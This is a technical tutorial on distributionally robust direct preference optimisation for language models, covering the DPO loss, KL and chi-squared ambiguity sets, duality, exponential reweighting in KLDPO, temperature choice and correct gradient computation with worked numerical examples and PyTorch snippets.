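# Training algorithms for distributionally robust preference optimisation

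## What robust preference training asks the optimiser to do

Distributionally robust preference optimisation is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between responses so that the model still does well when prompts, users or labels differ from those in the training data. Ordinary preference training minimises the average loss over the comparisons in the dataset, whereas robust training minimises the worst average loss over a set of probability distributions near the dataset. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the general theory to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

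The case for robust preference training is that the people who label a dataset are rarely the people who use the model. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) points to differences in region, demographics, language and time period. Preference shift is the gap between the preferences in the training data and those of the people who later use the model.

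Robust preference training is computationally difficult because the worst average is itself the solution of an optimisation problem. That solution changes at every training step, since updating the model changes which data it performs worst on. Most work in this field tries to replace the inner problem with something practical to compute during training.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair is a prompt x together with two responses, one of which, y⁺, a rater preferred to the other, y⁻. The rater may be a person, another language model or a scoring model. Most methods account for the labels with the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which each response has a hidden numerical reward r and the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

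P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Equal rewards give an even split, and a lead of one unit gives 73 per cent. Only the difference between the rewards matters.

Before 2023 the usual way to train on such pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback: fit a reward model to the labels, then adjust the language model, or policy, to earn a high reward. A penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, holds the policy π near a frozen reference policy π_ref, normally the same model before preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the reward model. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty has an exact form,

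π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). When this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, Z(x) cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a logistic loss on the policy itself, the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

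m = β [ log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ]

loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)).

The number m is the margin of the pair. In an example with β = 0.1, the preferred response has log-probability −42 under the policy and −45 under the reference, while the rejected response has −52 and −50. The log-ratios are +3 and −2, their difference is 5, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. With the opposite label, the margin would be −0.5 and the loss 0.974. Reversing a label always raises the loss by m, which is useful when the labels are in doubt.

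The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with a strength of β σ(−m). For the pair above, σ(−m) is 0.378; for a pair that the policy orders badly, it approaches 1. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the σ(−m) factor can make the model degenerate. Plain DPO therefore already gives more weight to the pairs it gets wrong, and a robust method multiplies this weight by a second one.

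### A batch of four pairs

A batch of four pairs with losses 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.4 (mean 1.0) is small enough to work through every algorithm by hand. Each pair's loss determines its margin, m = −log(exp(loss) − 1), and the factor in its gradient, σ(−m) = 1 − exp(−loss).

| Pair | Loss | Margin m | σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.51 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.38 | 0.59 |
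| 4 | 2.4 | −2.30 | 0.91 |

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and every loss is log 2, or 0.693. Pairs 3 and 4 have higher losses than this because the policy has moved, relative to the reference, towards the response that the rater rejected. Pair 4 may record the view of a minority that the model serves badly, or its label may be wrong. Its loss would be about 0.095 if the label were reversed. The loss alone does not show which explanation is correct, and a method that reacts to high losses treats both cases alike.

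### The minimum of a maximum

The nominal distribution is the one the training data came from, in practice a weight of 1/n on each of the n examples. An ambiguity set, or ball, contains every distribution Q within a stated distance ρ, the radius, of the nominal distribution P̂. Robust training of the parameters θ is then the problem

min over θ of max over Q with D(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ of the average loss under Q.

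The inner maximum is the robust loss. At ρ = 0, the ball contains only P̂ and the problem is ordinary DPO. If the ball is large enough to allow any weights on the four pairs, the maximum puts all the weight on pair 4 and the robust loss is 2.4. Kuhn and colleagues place this approach between two older ones: stochastic programming, which assumes a single distribution is correct, and robust optimisation, which guards against the worst single outcome and is often too cautious to be useful.

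Several distances D are in use. For a set that gives the examples weights w₁, …, wₙ, the common ones are

- KL divergence: the sum of wᵢ log(n wᵢ)
- chi-squared divergence: the average of (n wᵢ − 1)²
- total variation: half the sum of |wᵢ − 1/n|.

If the four pairs receive weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, the average loss rises from 1.0 to 1.28. The distance from equal weights is 0.054 in KL, 0.12 in chi-squared and 0.15 in total variation, so a radius can only be interpreted together with its divergence. Definitions of the same divergence can also differ. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) defines chi-squared as above, while Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, include a factor of ½, which would make the same distance 0.06. Copying a radius from one convention to the other therefore doubles or halves the divergence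 allowed.

The order of the two operations also matters. The policy is chosen first, and the worst distribution is then chosen in response to it. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, compare this to a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower replies. If the distribution is chosen first and the policy adapts to it, the optimal value is equal or lower. For losses that are convex in the parameters, minimax theorems show that the two values are equal under mild conditions. This equality is not guaranteed for neural networks, so an algorithm that solves the reversed problem may be solving an easier one.

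### Why alternating gradient steps do not carry over

Machine learning has a standard method for problems of this kind, used in generative adversarial networks. A generator produces imitations of the data, a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real data, and training alternates gradient steps between the two. Dong (2026) warns in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that when both players are neural networks, this alternation can cycle or settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. But both players at least have parameters to adjust, and the generator can produce new samples on demand.

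In robust DPO, the adversary is a distribution over prompts, responses and labels. Xu and colleagues point out that this distribution has no parameters to update by gradient, and that we can't sample from it to measure the loss, because every example in the dataset came from the nominal distribution rather than another distribution in the ball.

This objection applies fully only when the ball contains unobserved text. If the ball contains only reweightings of n known examples, the adversary's parameters can be the n weights, and the loss under any distribution in the ball is a weighted average of the known losses. Dong therefore lists alternating updates of the weights and the policy as one workable approximation. These updates are still awkward for whole datasets. UltraFeedback, the preference dataset Kim and colleagues use in their experiments, has 60,000 pairs, so an adversary would need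 60,000 weights and would update each perhaps once per pass, while every policy step changed all the losses. The best weights for given losses also have simple formulas, so there is little reason to approximate them by gradient ascent. Alternating updates are useful mainly when the weights belong to a few groups.

### Duality

Kuhn and colleagues use the term "nature's subproblem" for finding the worst distribution when the model parameters are fixed. This problem generally has infinitely many unknowns, because a distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome. Duality replaces it with the dual form, a minimisation over a few numbers.

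The four pairs show how, with a chi-squared ball of radius 0.12. Drop the rule that the weights must stay inside the ball, and instead charge a price λ for every unit of divergence above 0.12, with a refund at the same rate for every unit below it. The adversary's best result at that price is

G(λ) = max over weights w of [ average loss under w − λ (χ²(w) − 0.12) ].

Weights inside the ball never pay a charge and often collect a refund. G(λ) is therefore at least as large as the robust loss, whatever λ ≥ 0 may be. That is weak duality: each price gives an upper bound on the worst case. The four losses have variance 0.715, and a little calculus gives

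G(λ) = 1 + 0.715/(4λ) + 0.12λ

for every λ of at least 0.4, the range in which all the weights stay non-negative. A price of 0.5 gives the bound 1.418, a price of 2 gives 1.329 and a price of 1 gives 1.299. The lowest bound is 1.293, at λ ≈ 1.22. Now take the weights 0.168, 0.199, 0.240 and 0.393. They lie on the edge of the ball, and the average loss under them is also 1.293. The smallest upper bound and an achievable value coincide, so both equal the robust loss. That is strong duality. (The rounder weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 sit on the edge of the same ball, but they reach only 1.28.)

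Strong duality holds for KL and chi-squared balls of positive radius around any finite dataset, because the average loss is linear in the weights, the ball is convex, and the nominal weights lie strictly inside it. The loss doesn't need to be convex in the model's parameters, so the method also works for neural networks. If only weak duality holds, minimising the dual form still minimises an upper bound on the robust loss, so any error overestimates that loss.

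A dual form with few variables can still be hard to compute. Strong duality also holds for balls in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, and Xu and colleagues use that result in their proofs. The dual form for these balls also has a single dual variable, but for each training example it contains a search over every point the example might move to. For text, that search is as hard as the original problem. Algorithms for such balls replace the search with an approximation, such as a gradient penalty.

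### Danskin's theorem

After finding the worst-case distribution, the optimiser needs the gradient of the robust loss with respect to the parameters. It can compute this gradient by differentiating the ordinary weighted loss with the worst-case weights held constant, even though those weights depend on the parameters through the losses. Danskin's theorem guarantees this when the ambiguity set is compact, the loss varies smoothly with the parameters and a single distribution is the worst. The weights already maximise the average loss, so the shift in them caused by a small change in the parameters has no first-order effect on the robust loss, and only the direct change in the losses contributes to the gradient.

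In code, this means computing the losses, computing the weights from them without tracking gradients, and backpropagating through the weighted sum. Kim and colleagues justify their update this way. If several distributions tie for worst, the robust loss has a kink at that point, and its slope in any direction is the largest of the tied distributions' slopes in that direction.

The batch shows what the extra weight does. Under plain DPO each pair contributes to the gradient in proportion to σ(−m), and pair 4 supplies 44 per cent of the total of these factors. Multiplying each factor by the worst-case weight from the chi-squared ball raises that share to 59 per cent. (The actual pull on the parameters depends also on the size and direction of each pair's log-probability gradients.)

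Danskin's theorem requires the weights to be the exact maximisers for the current parameters and the intended uncertainty set, a condition that practical methods often meet only approximately. Weights from a small sample of the data, from parameters several steps old or from a hand-set constant give the gradient of a different objective. Optimising that objective may still produce a good model, but guarantees proved for the intended set do not automatically apply.

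### What may shift

Before choosing a divergence an implementer has to decide which part of the data the adversary may alter. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, separate the parts by factorising the distribution of the data within each group of users:

P(prompt) × P(two responses | prompt) × P(label | prompt, responses).

There is also the mix of groups, which is the share of the data that each group supplies. Their own method sets separate radii for the mix of groups, the prompts and the labels. It holds the distribution of responses fixed because the response pairs in an offline dataset have already been chosen.

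Xu and colleagues take the broadest option and let the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels move within one ball. This needs no information about who wrote which label. Kim and colleagues object that it lets the adversary put weight on prompts and responses that will hardly ever occur, and that guarding against them lowers the policy's performance on real data. They argue that the developer controls the prompts and responses, drawing the prompts from a known pool and generating the responses with a known model, whereas disagreement and error among raters persist however much data one collects. Their ball therefore covers only the probability of each label given the responses. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) does the same for rankings of longer lists.

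Whether the ball should cover changes in prompts as well as labels depends on the deployment. If a company fine-tunes on its own users' prompts and labels them with another model, the labels are the greater risk. A company that trains on one country's questions and sells in another should expect the prompts to change, and a label-only ball doesn't protect against that. Kim and colleagues' argument relies on the developer controlling the prompts that users will send, but developers often control only the training prompts.

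Groups offer a coarser choice. If the dataset records which region, language or annotator pool each pair came from, the adversary may alter only the group weights, and the robust problem becomes

min over θ of max over group weights ω of the sum over groups g of ω_g × (average loss in group g).

Suppose pairs 1 and 2 come from one group and pairs 3 and 4 from another. The group averages are 0.35 and 1.65, so with no limit on the group weights the robust loss is 1.65. The adversary can no longer raise the weight on pair 4 without also raising the weight on pair 3. This reduces the influence of one wrong label, but it requires group labels and does not change the distribution within each group.

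A KL ball over whole examples also allows fewer shifts in preference when it is centred on a dataset than when it is centred on the population. In the population, a prompt and two responses occur with both labels, in the proportions given by the Bradley-Terry model, so the ball includes distributions in which the majority preference for that pair is reversed. In a typical dataset, each pair occurs once, with one label, so the ball can change the example's weight but cannot reverse its label. If the concern is a population that prefers shorter answers to the same questions, reweighting helps only to the extent that the dataset already contains raters who preferred them.

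### Reweighting observed examples or moving them

That limit holds for a whole class of balls, including those defined by KL and chi-squared. Both divergences take the ratio t of Q's probability to the nominal probability at each point and average a function φ(t), which is t log t for KL and (t − 1)² for chi-squared. At a point with no nominal probability, the ratio is infinite. Because φ(t)/t grows without bound for both functions, putting any probability on such a point makes the divergence infinite. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) stresses that these balls therefore contain no distribution with mass outside the nominal support. Around a dataset, they contain only reweightings of the dataset, so the robust loss can never exceed the largest loss in the data, which is 2.4 for the four pairs.

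Total variation is a borderline case because, for its function φ(t) = ½|t − 1|, the ratio φ(t)/t approaches ½ instead of growing without bound. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 therefore lets the adversary move a tenth of the probability anywhere, including onto a pair of responses that nobody has written. If the ball covered all possible text, the robust loss would include the highest loss that any possible pair could have. A usable algorithm has to confine the ball to the observed examples, and a description of the method should state this restriction.

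Wasserstein balls allow probability to move to new points but limit how much can move and how far. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total movement needed to turn one into the other, where each move counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance. Moving one of the four pairs, which has weight ¼, by 0.4 units adds 0.1 to the total. The ball thus includes slightly altered versions of the training examples, and their losses may exceed 2.4. Jian and Yang point out that the Wasserstein distance becomes total variation if every move counts as distance 1, however far it goes, and staying in place counts as 0. Wasserstein balls are distinctive because they use a graded distance, so shorter moves add less to the total.

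The 2016 paper concludes from numerical tests that Wasserstein balls give more realistic worst cases than divergence balls. Those tests used histograms over numerical outcomes, where distance has an obvious meaning. Text has no such built-in distance, so prompts and responses must first be converted to vectors, and the ball protects against changes that are small in that vector space. Dong lists as a limitation of robust DPO that the transport cost may not match what people consider similar. For example, inserting "not" into a prompt may barely move its vector but reverse the preferred answer. Reweighting needs no measure of similarity, but it protects only against situations that some training example already represents.

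### The ball around the data and the penalty around the reference policy

Robust DPO uses KL divergence in two unrelated ways. The ambiguity set uses it to limit how far the distribution over training examples can shift, with radius ρ. In the derivation of DPO, it penalises the policy for moving its distribution over responses away from the reference model's, with strength β. The code has no separate term for this penalty because it enters implicitly, through the reference model in the margin, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

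Xu and colleagues distinguish exogenous shift, such as drift in users' preferences, from endogenous shift, in which training moves the policy away from the model that produced the data. The ambiguity set addresses exogenous shift, and the penalty addresses endogenous shift. A policy that strays far from the reference begins to favour responses the dataset has no evidence about, a failure known as overoptimisation. Raising the penalty weight β is therefore not a substitute for raising the ambiguity set's radius ρ, or vice versa.

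Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), the method of Huang and colleagues, invites confusion here, because its name suggests a chi-squared ball around the data. It has no such ball, no adversary and no worst-case weights; each pair counts 1/n, as in DPO. The chi-squared divergence in it measures the distance of the policy from the reference. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation, and they add a chi-squared penalty to it. Repeating the derivation of DPO with the combined penalty replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio z = π/π_ref with

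φ(z) = z + log z,

and they also clip the resulting margin to a fixed range. In the numerical pair above, the log-ratios +3 and −2 correspond to z = 20.1 and z = 0.135. The new function gives 23.1 and −1.9, so at β = 0.1 the margin before clipping is about 2.5 instead of 0.5, and the loss is 0.08 instead of 0.47. The pair counts as nearly solved at a point where DPO would still push the preferred response's probability upwards.

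If R is the largest possible reward, the best policy under the KL penalty can multiply the reference probability of a response by as much as exp(R/β). Under the mixed penalty, the limit is on the order of 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. Huang and colleagues use this tighter limit to prove that χPO competes with any policy whose responses the data cover well, even where the data cover other policies badly.

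That guarantee assumes that the training pairs come from the reference policy and that their labels follow a single Bradley-Terry reward, so it does not cover users whose rewards differ. A programmer could compute each pair's loss with χPO's function and then apply worst-case weights to the losses, but the combined objective would need its own analysis.

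## Training against a KL ball with exponential weights

The worst-case distribution in a KL ball has an unusually simple form. Each example's weight is an exponential function of its loss, and one number controls how steeply the weights increase with loss. KLDPO, which Xu and colleagues built on this result, adds only a few lines to an ordinary DPO training loop. The hard parts are choosing that number and differentiating the weighted loss correctly.

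### The dual form and the worst-case weights

Write ℓᵢ for the loss of example i, KL(w) for the sum of wᵢ log(n wᵢ), and M(λ) for the average of exp(ℓᵢ/λ) over the n examples. As with the chi-squared ball earlier, replace the limit on divergence with a price λ, so that the adversary maximises

Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ − λ (KL(w) − ρ).

Now define the exponential weights vᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/λ) / (n M(λ)), which sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives ℓᵢ = λ log(n vᵢ) + λ log M(λ). Substituting this for ℓᵢ turns the adversary's objective, for any weights w, into

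λρ + λ log M(λ) − λ Σ wᵢ log(wᵢ/vᵢ).

The last sum is the KL divergence of w from v. It is never negative and equals zero only when w = v, so the adversary's best reply to the price λ is the set of exponential weights. By strong duality, the lowest of the resulting bounds is the robust loss:

robust loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + λ log [ (1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/λ) ] }.

The slope of the bracketed expression with respect to λ is ρ − KL(v), so the minimum is at the λ for which the exponential weights have a divergence of ρ. There is only one such λ, because KL(v) falls steadily as λ rises.

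A very large radius is an exception. Putting all the weight on the single worst of n examples gives a divergence of log n, or 1.386 for four pairs. If ρ is at least that large, the minimum is at λ = 0 and the robust loss is the highest loss in the data. When k examples tie for the highest loss, the threshold is log(n/k). Xu and colleagues leave this case out of their proofs because the highest possible loss normally has almost no probability in the population.

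For the DPO loss, exp(loss) = 1/σ(m), where σ(m) is the probability that the policy implies for the recorded label. The weight of a pair is therefore proportional to σ(m) raised to the power −1/λ. At λ = 1, a pair whose label has an implied probability of 9 per cent gets ten times the weight of a pair whose label has an implied probability of 90 per cent.

### KLDPO line by line

The algorithm takes the preference data, the reference policy, an initial policy, a learning rate and a temperature τ. The temperature takes the place of λ, and no radius appears among the inputs. KLDPO then repeats these steps until the policy converges:

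1. Compute the DPO loss ℓᵢ of each pair under the current policy.
2. Compute weights P(i) proportional to exp((ℓᵢ − mean loss)/τ).
3. Form the weighted loss, Σ P(i) ℓᵢ.
4. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss.

Subtracting the mean in step 2 multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so it has no effect once the weights are normalised to sum to 1. It does matter if the code uses (1/n) exp((ℓᵢ − mean)/τ) as the weight without normalising. For these weights to sum to 1, the constant subtracted would have to be τ log M(τ), and the mean loss is a lower bound on that. For the batch of four pairs at τ = 1, the constant is 1.41 and the mean loss is 1.0. The unnormalised weights would sum to 1.50 at τ = 1 and to about 300,000 at τ = 0.1, effectively multiplying the learning rate by those sums.

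Large models train on many processors, or workers, each holding only a few pairs. Xu and colleagues report that averaging the losses on each worker separately makes the weights very noisy. They therefore use an all-gather, which copies every worker's losses to all the others, and average over the full batch. The normalising sum must also cover the full batch, because if each worker normalised over its own pairs, the mean would cancel and the all-gather would change nothing. If the training framework averages gradients over workers, as many do, each worker must also multiply its share of the weighted loss by the number of workers. Even a full batch is a small sample of the dataset, and this biases the robust loss.

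### The batch at several temperatures

The table gives the exponential weights for the four losses 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.4. The effective number of pairs is 1/Σwᵢ², which is 4 for equal weights and 1 when a single pair has all the weight.

| τ | Weights of pairs 1 to 4 | Weighted loss | τ log M(τ) | KL from equal weights | Effective pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.210, 0.223, 0.241, 0.326 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 0.016 | 3.9 |
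| 2 | 0.152, 0.176, 0.215, 0.456 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 0.105 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.075, 0.101, 0.150, 0.674 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.011, 0.021, 0.046, 0.922 | 2.27 | 1.75 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.000, 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 | 2.40 | 2.26 | 1.386 | 1.0 |

At τ = 0.1, pair 3 has a weight of about 3 in 10 million, and the update is effectively a DPO step on pair 4 alone. If pair 4 is mislabelled, the policy learns almost nothing from that step except the error.

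Lower temperatures also make training noisier. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same trade-off for its own exponential weights, where a lower temperature brings the objective closer to the exact worst case but raises the variance of the gradient and reduces the effective sample size.

At τ = 1, each pair's weight is proportional to 1/σ(m) and the DPO gradient contributes a factor σ(−m), so the pair's pull is proportional to exp(−m). This is the gradient of the exponential loss, which the classification algorithm AdaBoost minimises. Pair 4 supplies 81 per cent of the total pull, up from 44 per cent under plain DPO. As a badly ordered pair's margin falls, its pull keeps growing relative to the other pairs, whereas under plain DPO it levels off.

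A temperature can only be interpreted together with β, because β sets the scale of the margins and hence the spread of the losses. Xu and colleagues used β = 0.1 to train GPT-2 on mixtures of emotions, and β = 0.01 to train Llama models on labels from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on several objectives. If two pairs have log-ratio differences of +10 and −10, their losses differ by 10β, which is 1 at the GPT-2 setting and 0.1 at the Llama setting.

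The table shows how many times more weight the badly ordered pair receives.

| Experiment | β | τ | Ratio of the two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion mixtures, GPT-2 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 1 | 7.4 to 2.7 |
| ArmoRM objectives, Llama | 0.01 | 1 and 5 | 1.11 and 1.02 |
| Leaderboard benchmarks, Llama | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.1 | about 500 million to 2.7 |

Unless the log-ratio differences reach the hundreds, KLDPO with τ at 1 or 5 and β at 0.01 is close to plain DPO, so any gain in those runs is hard to attribute to reweighting. But at τ = 0.005, a few pairs can dominate a batch. Both points assume that the code divides each pair's unscaled loss by τ, so it is worth checking the released code for rescaling or clipping of the losses before reusing a published temperature.

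### A fixed temperature or a fixed radius

When λ stays at τ, the term λρ is a constant and drops out of the gradient. Training then minimises

τ log M(τ) = max over w of [ Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ − τ KL(w) ].

This problem penalises divergence with coefficient τ but does not limit it. For the batch at τ = 1, the penalised value is 1.41 and the divergence is 0.41. Adding back τ times the divergence gives 1.82, which is the robust loss for a KL ball of radius 0.41.

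The fixed-temperature approximation assigns a temperature τ to each radius of the KL ball and holds it fixed while the policy changes. The assignment is exact for only one set of losses, because the KL divergence depends on the losses divided by τ. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this name in a derivation of Dr. DPO, a related method for noisy labels that *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced.

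At the start of training all the losses are equal, so the weights are too, and the implied radius is zero at any temperature. For the four-pair batch at τ = 1, the radius is 0.41. If further training halved all four losses, the radius would fall to 0.105. If training instead reduced the first three losses to 0.1 while pair 4's loss rose to 3.0, the radius would grow to 0.82. Readers therefore can't tell from τ alone how large a shift a model was trained to withstand.

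Training with a fixed temperature still leads to a solution of some fixed-radius problem. Suppose training converges and the final weights have divergence ρ̂. The worst-case weights for a ball of radius ρ̂ are then the same exponential weights, so the gradient of the robust loss for that radius is also zero. The developer can't choose the radius in advance but can measure it after training, ideally over the whole dataset.

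Xu and colleagues prove that KLDPO's estimated parameters approach the robust optimum with an error that shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. The proof assumes log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters up to normalisation, and data that cover the relevant responses well. The result applies to the exact minimiser for a fixed radius, whereas the algorithm fixes τ.

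The bound also contains the factor exp(L/λ_min), where L is the largest possible loss and λ_min is the smallest allowed value of λ. Since L is at least 0.693, allowing λ to fall to 0.005 makes this factor at least exp(139), or about 10⁶⁰. The bound is therefore uninformative at the lowest temperatures in the leaderboard runs.

In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2025) also identify a gap in the proof. The proof shows that the robust loss on the sample is close to the true robust loss for parameters chosen in advance, but then applies this result to parameters fitted to the same sample. Sahu and Wells give an argument that holds for all parameters at once. They also derive a faster rate for KLDPO, with a squared error of order d/n up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters. Their improvement also concerns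 the fixed-radius problem.

### Solving for λ at a fixed radius

To keep the radius fixed, the training loop must find a new λ whenever the losses change. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) presents a reinforcement learning method that weights segments of responses instead of preference pairs. At each update, the method finds the λ that minimises the dual form for a KL radius of 0.01, computes the exponential weights and trains on the weighted loss.

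The segments have unequal nominal weights because each response divides the same total weight among its segments. The derivation above still holds with nominal weights pᵢ, except that M(λ) becomes the average under p and the worst-case weights become proportional to pᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/λ).

Bisection is enough to find λ, since the divergence falls steadily as λ rises:

1. If ρ is at least log(n/k), where k examples tie for the highest loss, divide the weight equally among those k examples and stop.
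2. Choose a low λ whose weights have a divergence above ρ and a high λ whose weights have a divergence below it.
3. Compute the exponential weights at the midpoint. If their divergence exceeds ρ, the midpoint becomes the new low end; otherwise it becomes the new high end.
4. Repeat step 3 until the divergence is close enough to ρ.

For the four pairs and a radius of 0.1, the search starts with λ between 1 and 5, where the divergences are 0.41 and 0.016. The midpoint, 3, gives 0.045, which is too low. The next midpoint, 2, gives 0.105, which is slightly too high. The search converges to λ ≈ 2.05, with weights of 0.154, 0.178, 0.217 and 0.451 and a robust loss of 1.40. For the radius of 0.01 that Jin and colleagues use, λ is about 6.2, pair 4 has a weight of 0.31 and the robust loss is 1.12. When the radius is small, √(variance/(2ρ)) is a good first guess for λ. It gives 1.89 for a radius of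 0.1 and 5.98 for a radius of 0.01.

The search takes little compute because it works on a list of losses that the model has already produced. Jin and colleagues report that training took 11 hours 41 minutes for the KL version and 11 hours 36 minutes for a chi-squared version that needs no search. The same pipeline took 10 hours without robust weighting, so most of the added time comes from something other than the search.

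*GeMPO* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method for diffusion models, adjusts its temperature by a gradient step during training instead of solving for λ exactly. It raises the temperature when the divergence of the weights is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below it. It computes the divergence as log n minus the entropy of the weights, which for the batch at τ = 1 is 1.386 − 0.976 = 0.41.

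*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) gives each state-action pair its own KL ball and therefore its own temperature, and trains a neural network to predict the temperatures. Robust DPO with one KL ball over the dataset needs only one temperature at a time, so searching for it is simpler than training a network.

The argument for a fixed radius is that its meaning stays the same as the losses change. *GeMPO* similarly argues that a fixed temperature becomes brittle because the values being weighted drift so much during training. DPO losses drift less because they always start at the same value, but their spread still changes.

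A fixed radius is a problem early in training because the weights depend only on the pattern of the losses, not their scale. Suppose the four losses are 0.685, 0.688, 0.692 and 0.707, which have the same pattern as the earlier batch but a hundredth of the spread. A radius of 0.41 again gives pair 4 a weight of 0.674, with λ = 0.01, although the differences may be noise. A fixed temperature of 1 would give it a weight of 0.253. When all the losses are equal, every distribution in the ball has the same expected loss, and the search drives λ to zero. A fixed-radius implementation therefore needs a lower limit on λ, or a few steps of plain DPO before reweighting begins.

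### Holding the weights constant

By Danskin's theorem, the correct gradient is Σ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ, with the weights held constant. If automatic differentiation also passes through the weights, it produces something else. The derivative of the exponential weight wⱼ with respect to ℓᵢ is wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)/τ when j = i and −wᵢwⱼ/τ otherwise. Adding these terms up, the coefficient on ∇ℓᵢ becomes

wᵢ [ 1 + (ℓᵢ − weighted mean loss)/τ ].

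At τ = 1 the weighted mean is 1.82, and the factors in brackets are −0.62, −0.32, 0.08 and 1.58. Gradient descent would raise the losses of pairs 1 and 2, pushing the policy away from the responses that raters preferred. At τ = 0.5 the factor is negative for three of the four pairs. The factor is negative whenever a loss is more than τ below the weighted mean.

The weighted loss equals the penalised value plus τ KL(w). Minimising this sum therefore also pushes the divergence down, and one way to reduce the divergence is to raise the low losses towards the high ones. A robust loss cannot fall in this way, because raising one example's loss never reduces the worst average over a set of distributions.

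The weights can also be only partly constant. PyTorch's ordinary all-gather copies values without their gradients, so a normalising sum built from the copies is constant, but the exponential in the numerator may still carry a gradient. The factor is then 1 + ℓᵢ/τ. Each pair's gradient keeps the right sign, but the overall gradient is too large and weights high losses too heavily. At τ = 0.005, a typical loss of 0.693 has a factor of about 140.

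A programmer can check which version a codebase computes by treating the four losses as free variables, backpropagating at τ = 1 and reading the gradients.

| Treatment of the weights | Gradients for pairs 1 to 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (correct) | 0.075, 0.101, 0.150, 0.674 | 1.00 |
| Fully differentiated | −0.046, −0.032, 0.012, 1.066 | 1.00 |
| Only the normalising sum constant | 0.090, 0.151, 0.286, 2.292 | 2.82 |

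The sum alone doesn't reveal full differentiation, so the test has to check the individual values. Any implementation of KLDPO is worth testing this way. The algorithm printed by Xu and colleagues takes the gradient of the whole weighted loss without marking the weights as constants. Read literally, it produces the negative coefficients, but their derivation of the worst-case weights requires them to be held constant. Their experiments used whichever gradient their released code computes.

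The gradient can still be wrong when an implementation fixes the radius and solves for λ. The weighted loss at the optimal λ equals the robust loss, so differentiating through both the weights and the search for λ would give the correct gradient. But most implementations treat the λ that the search returns as a constant. If they still differentiate through the weights, the gradient contains the same faulty factor, with λ in place of τ.

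### The log-mean-exp form

Differentiating the penalised value directly avoids the question. The derivative of τ log[(1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/τ)] with respect to ℓᵢ is

exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ/τ) = wᵢ,

which is the correct coefficient, with no need to stop any gradient. In PyTorch, the following two versions have the same gradient:

```python
# Weighted loss with constant weights
w = torch.softmax(losses.detach() / tau, dim=0)
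objective = (w * losses).sum()

# Log-mean-exp form
objective = tau * (torch.logsumexp(losses / tau, dim=0) - math.log(n))
```

At τ = 1, the first has a value of 1.82 and the second has a value of 1.41. A training curve should show the second, because the first can rise while the objective falls. With several workers, the log-mean-exp form needs the losses from all of them, and each worker must replace the gathered copies of its own losses with the differentiable originals.

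Small temperatures also cause numerical problems. The largest number in 32-bit floating point is about exp(88.7). At τ = 0.005 a loss of 0.693 gives exp(139), which overflows. Subtracting the mean loss, as in the printed KLDPO algorithm, is not enough, since any loss more than 0.44 above the mean still overflows. The safe method is to subtract the largest loss:

τ log M(τ) = ℓ_max + τ log[ (1/n) Σ exp((ℓᵢ − ℓ_max)/τ) ].

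Every exponent is then zero or negative, and at least one term equals 1, so the sum cannot overflow or underflow to zero. The library functions softmax and logsumexp subtract the maximum automatically, but hand-written exponentials do not.

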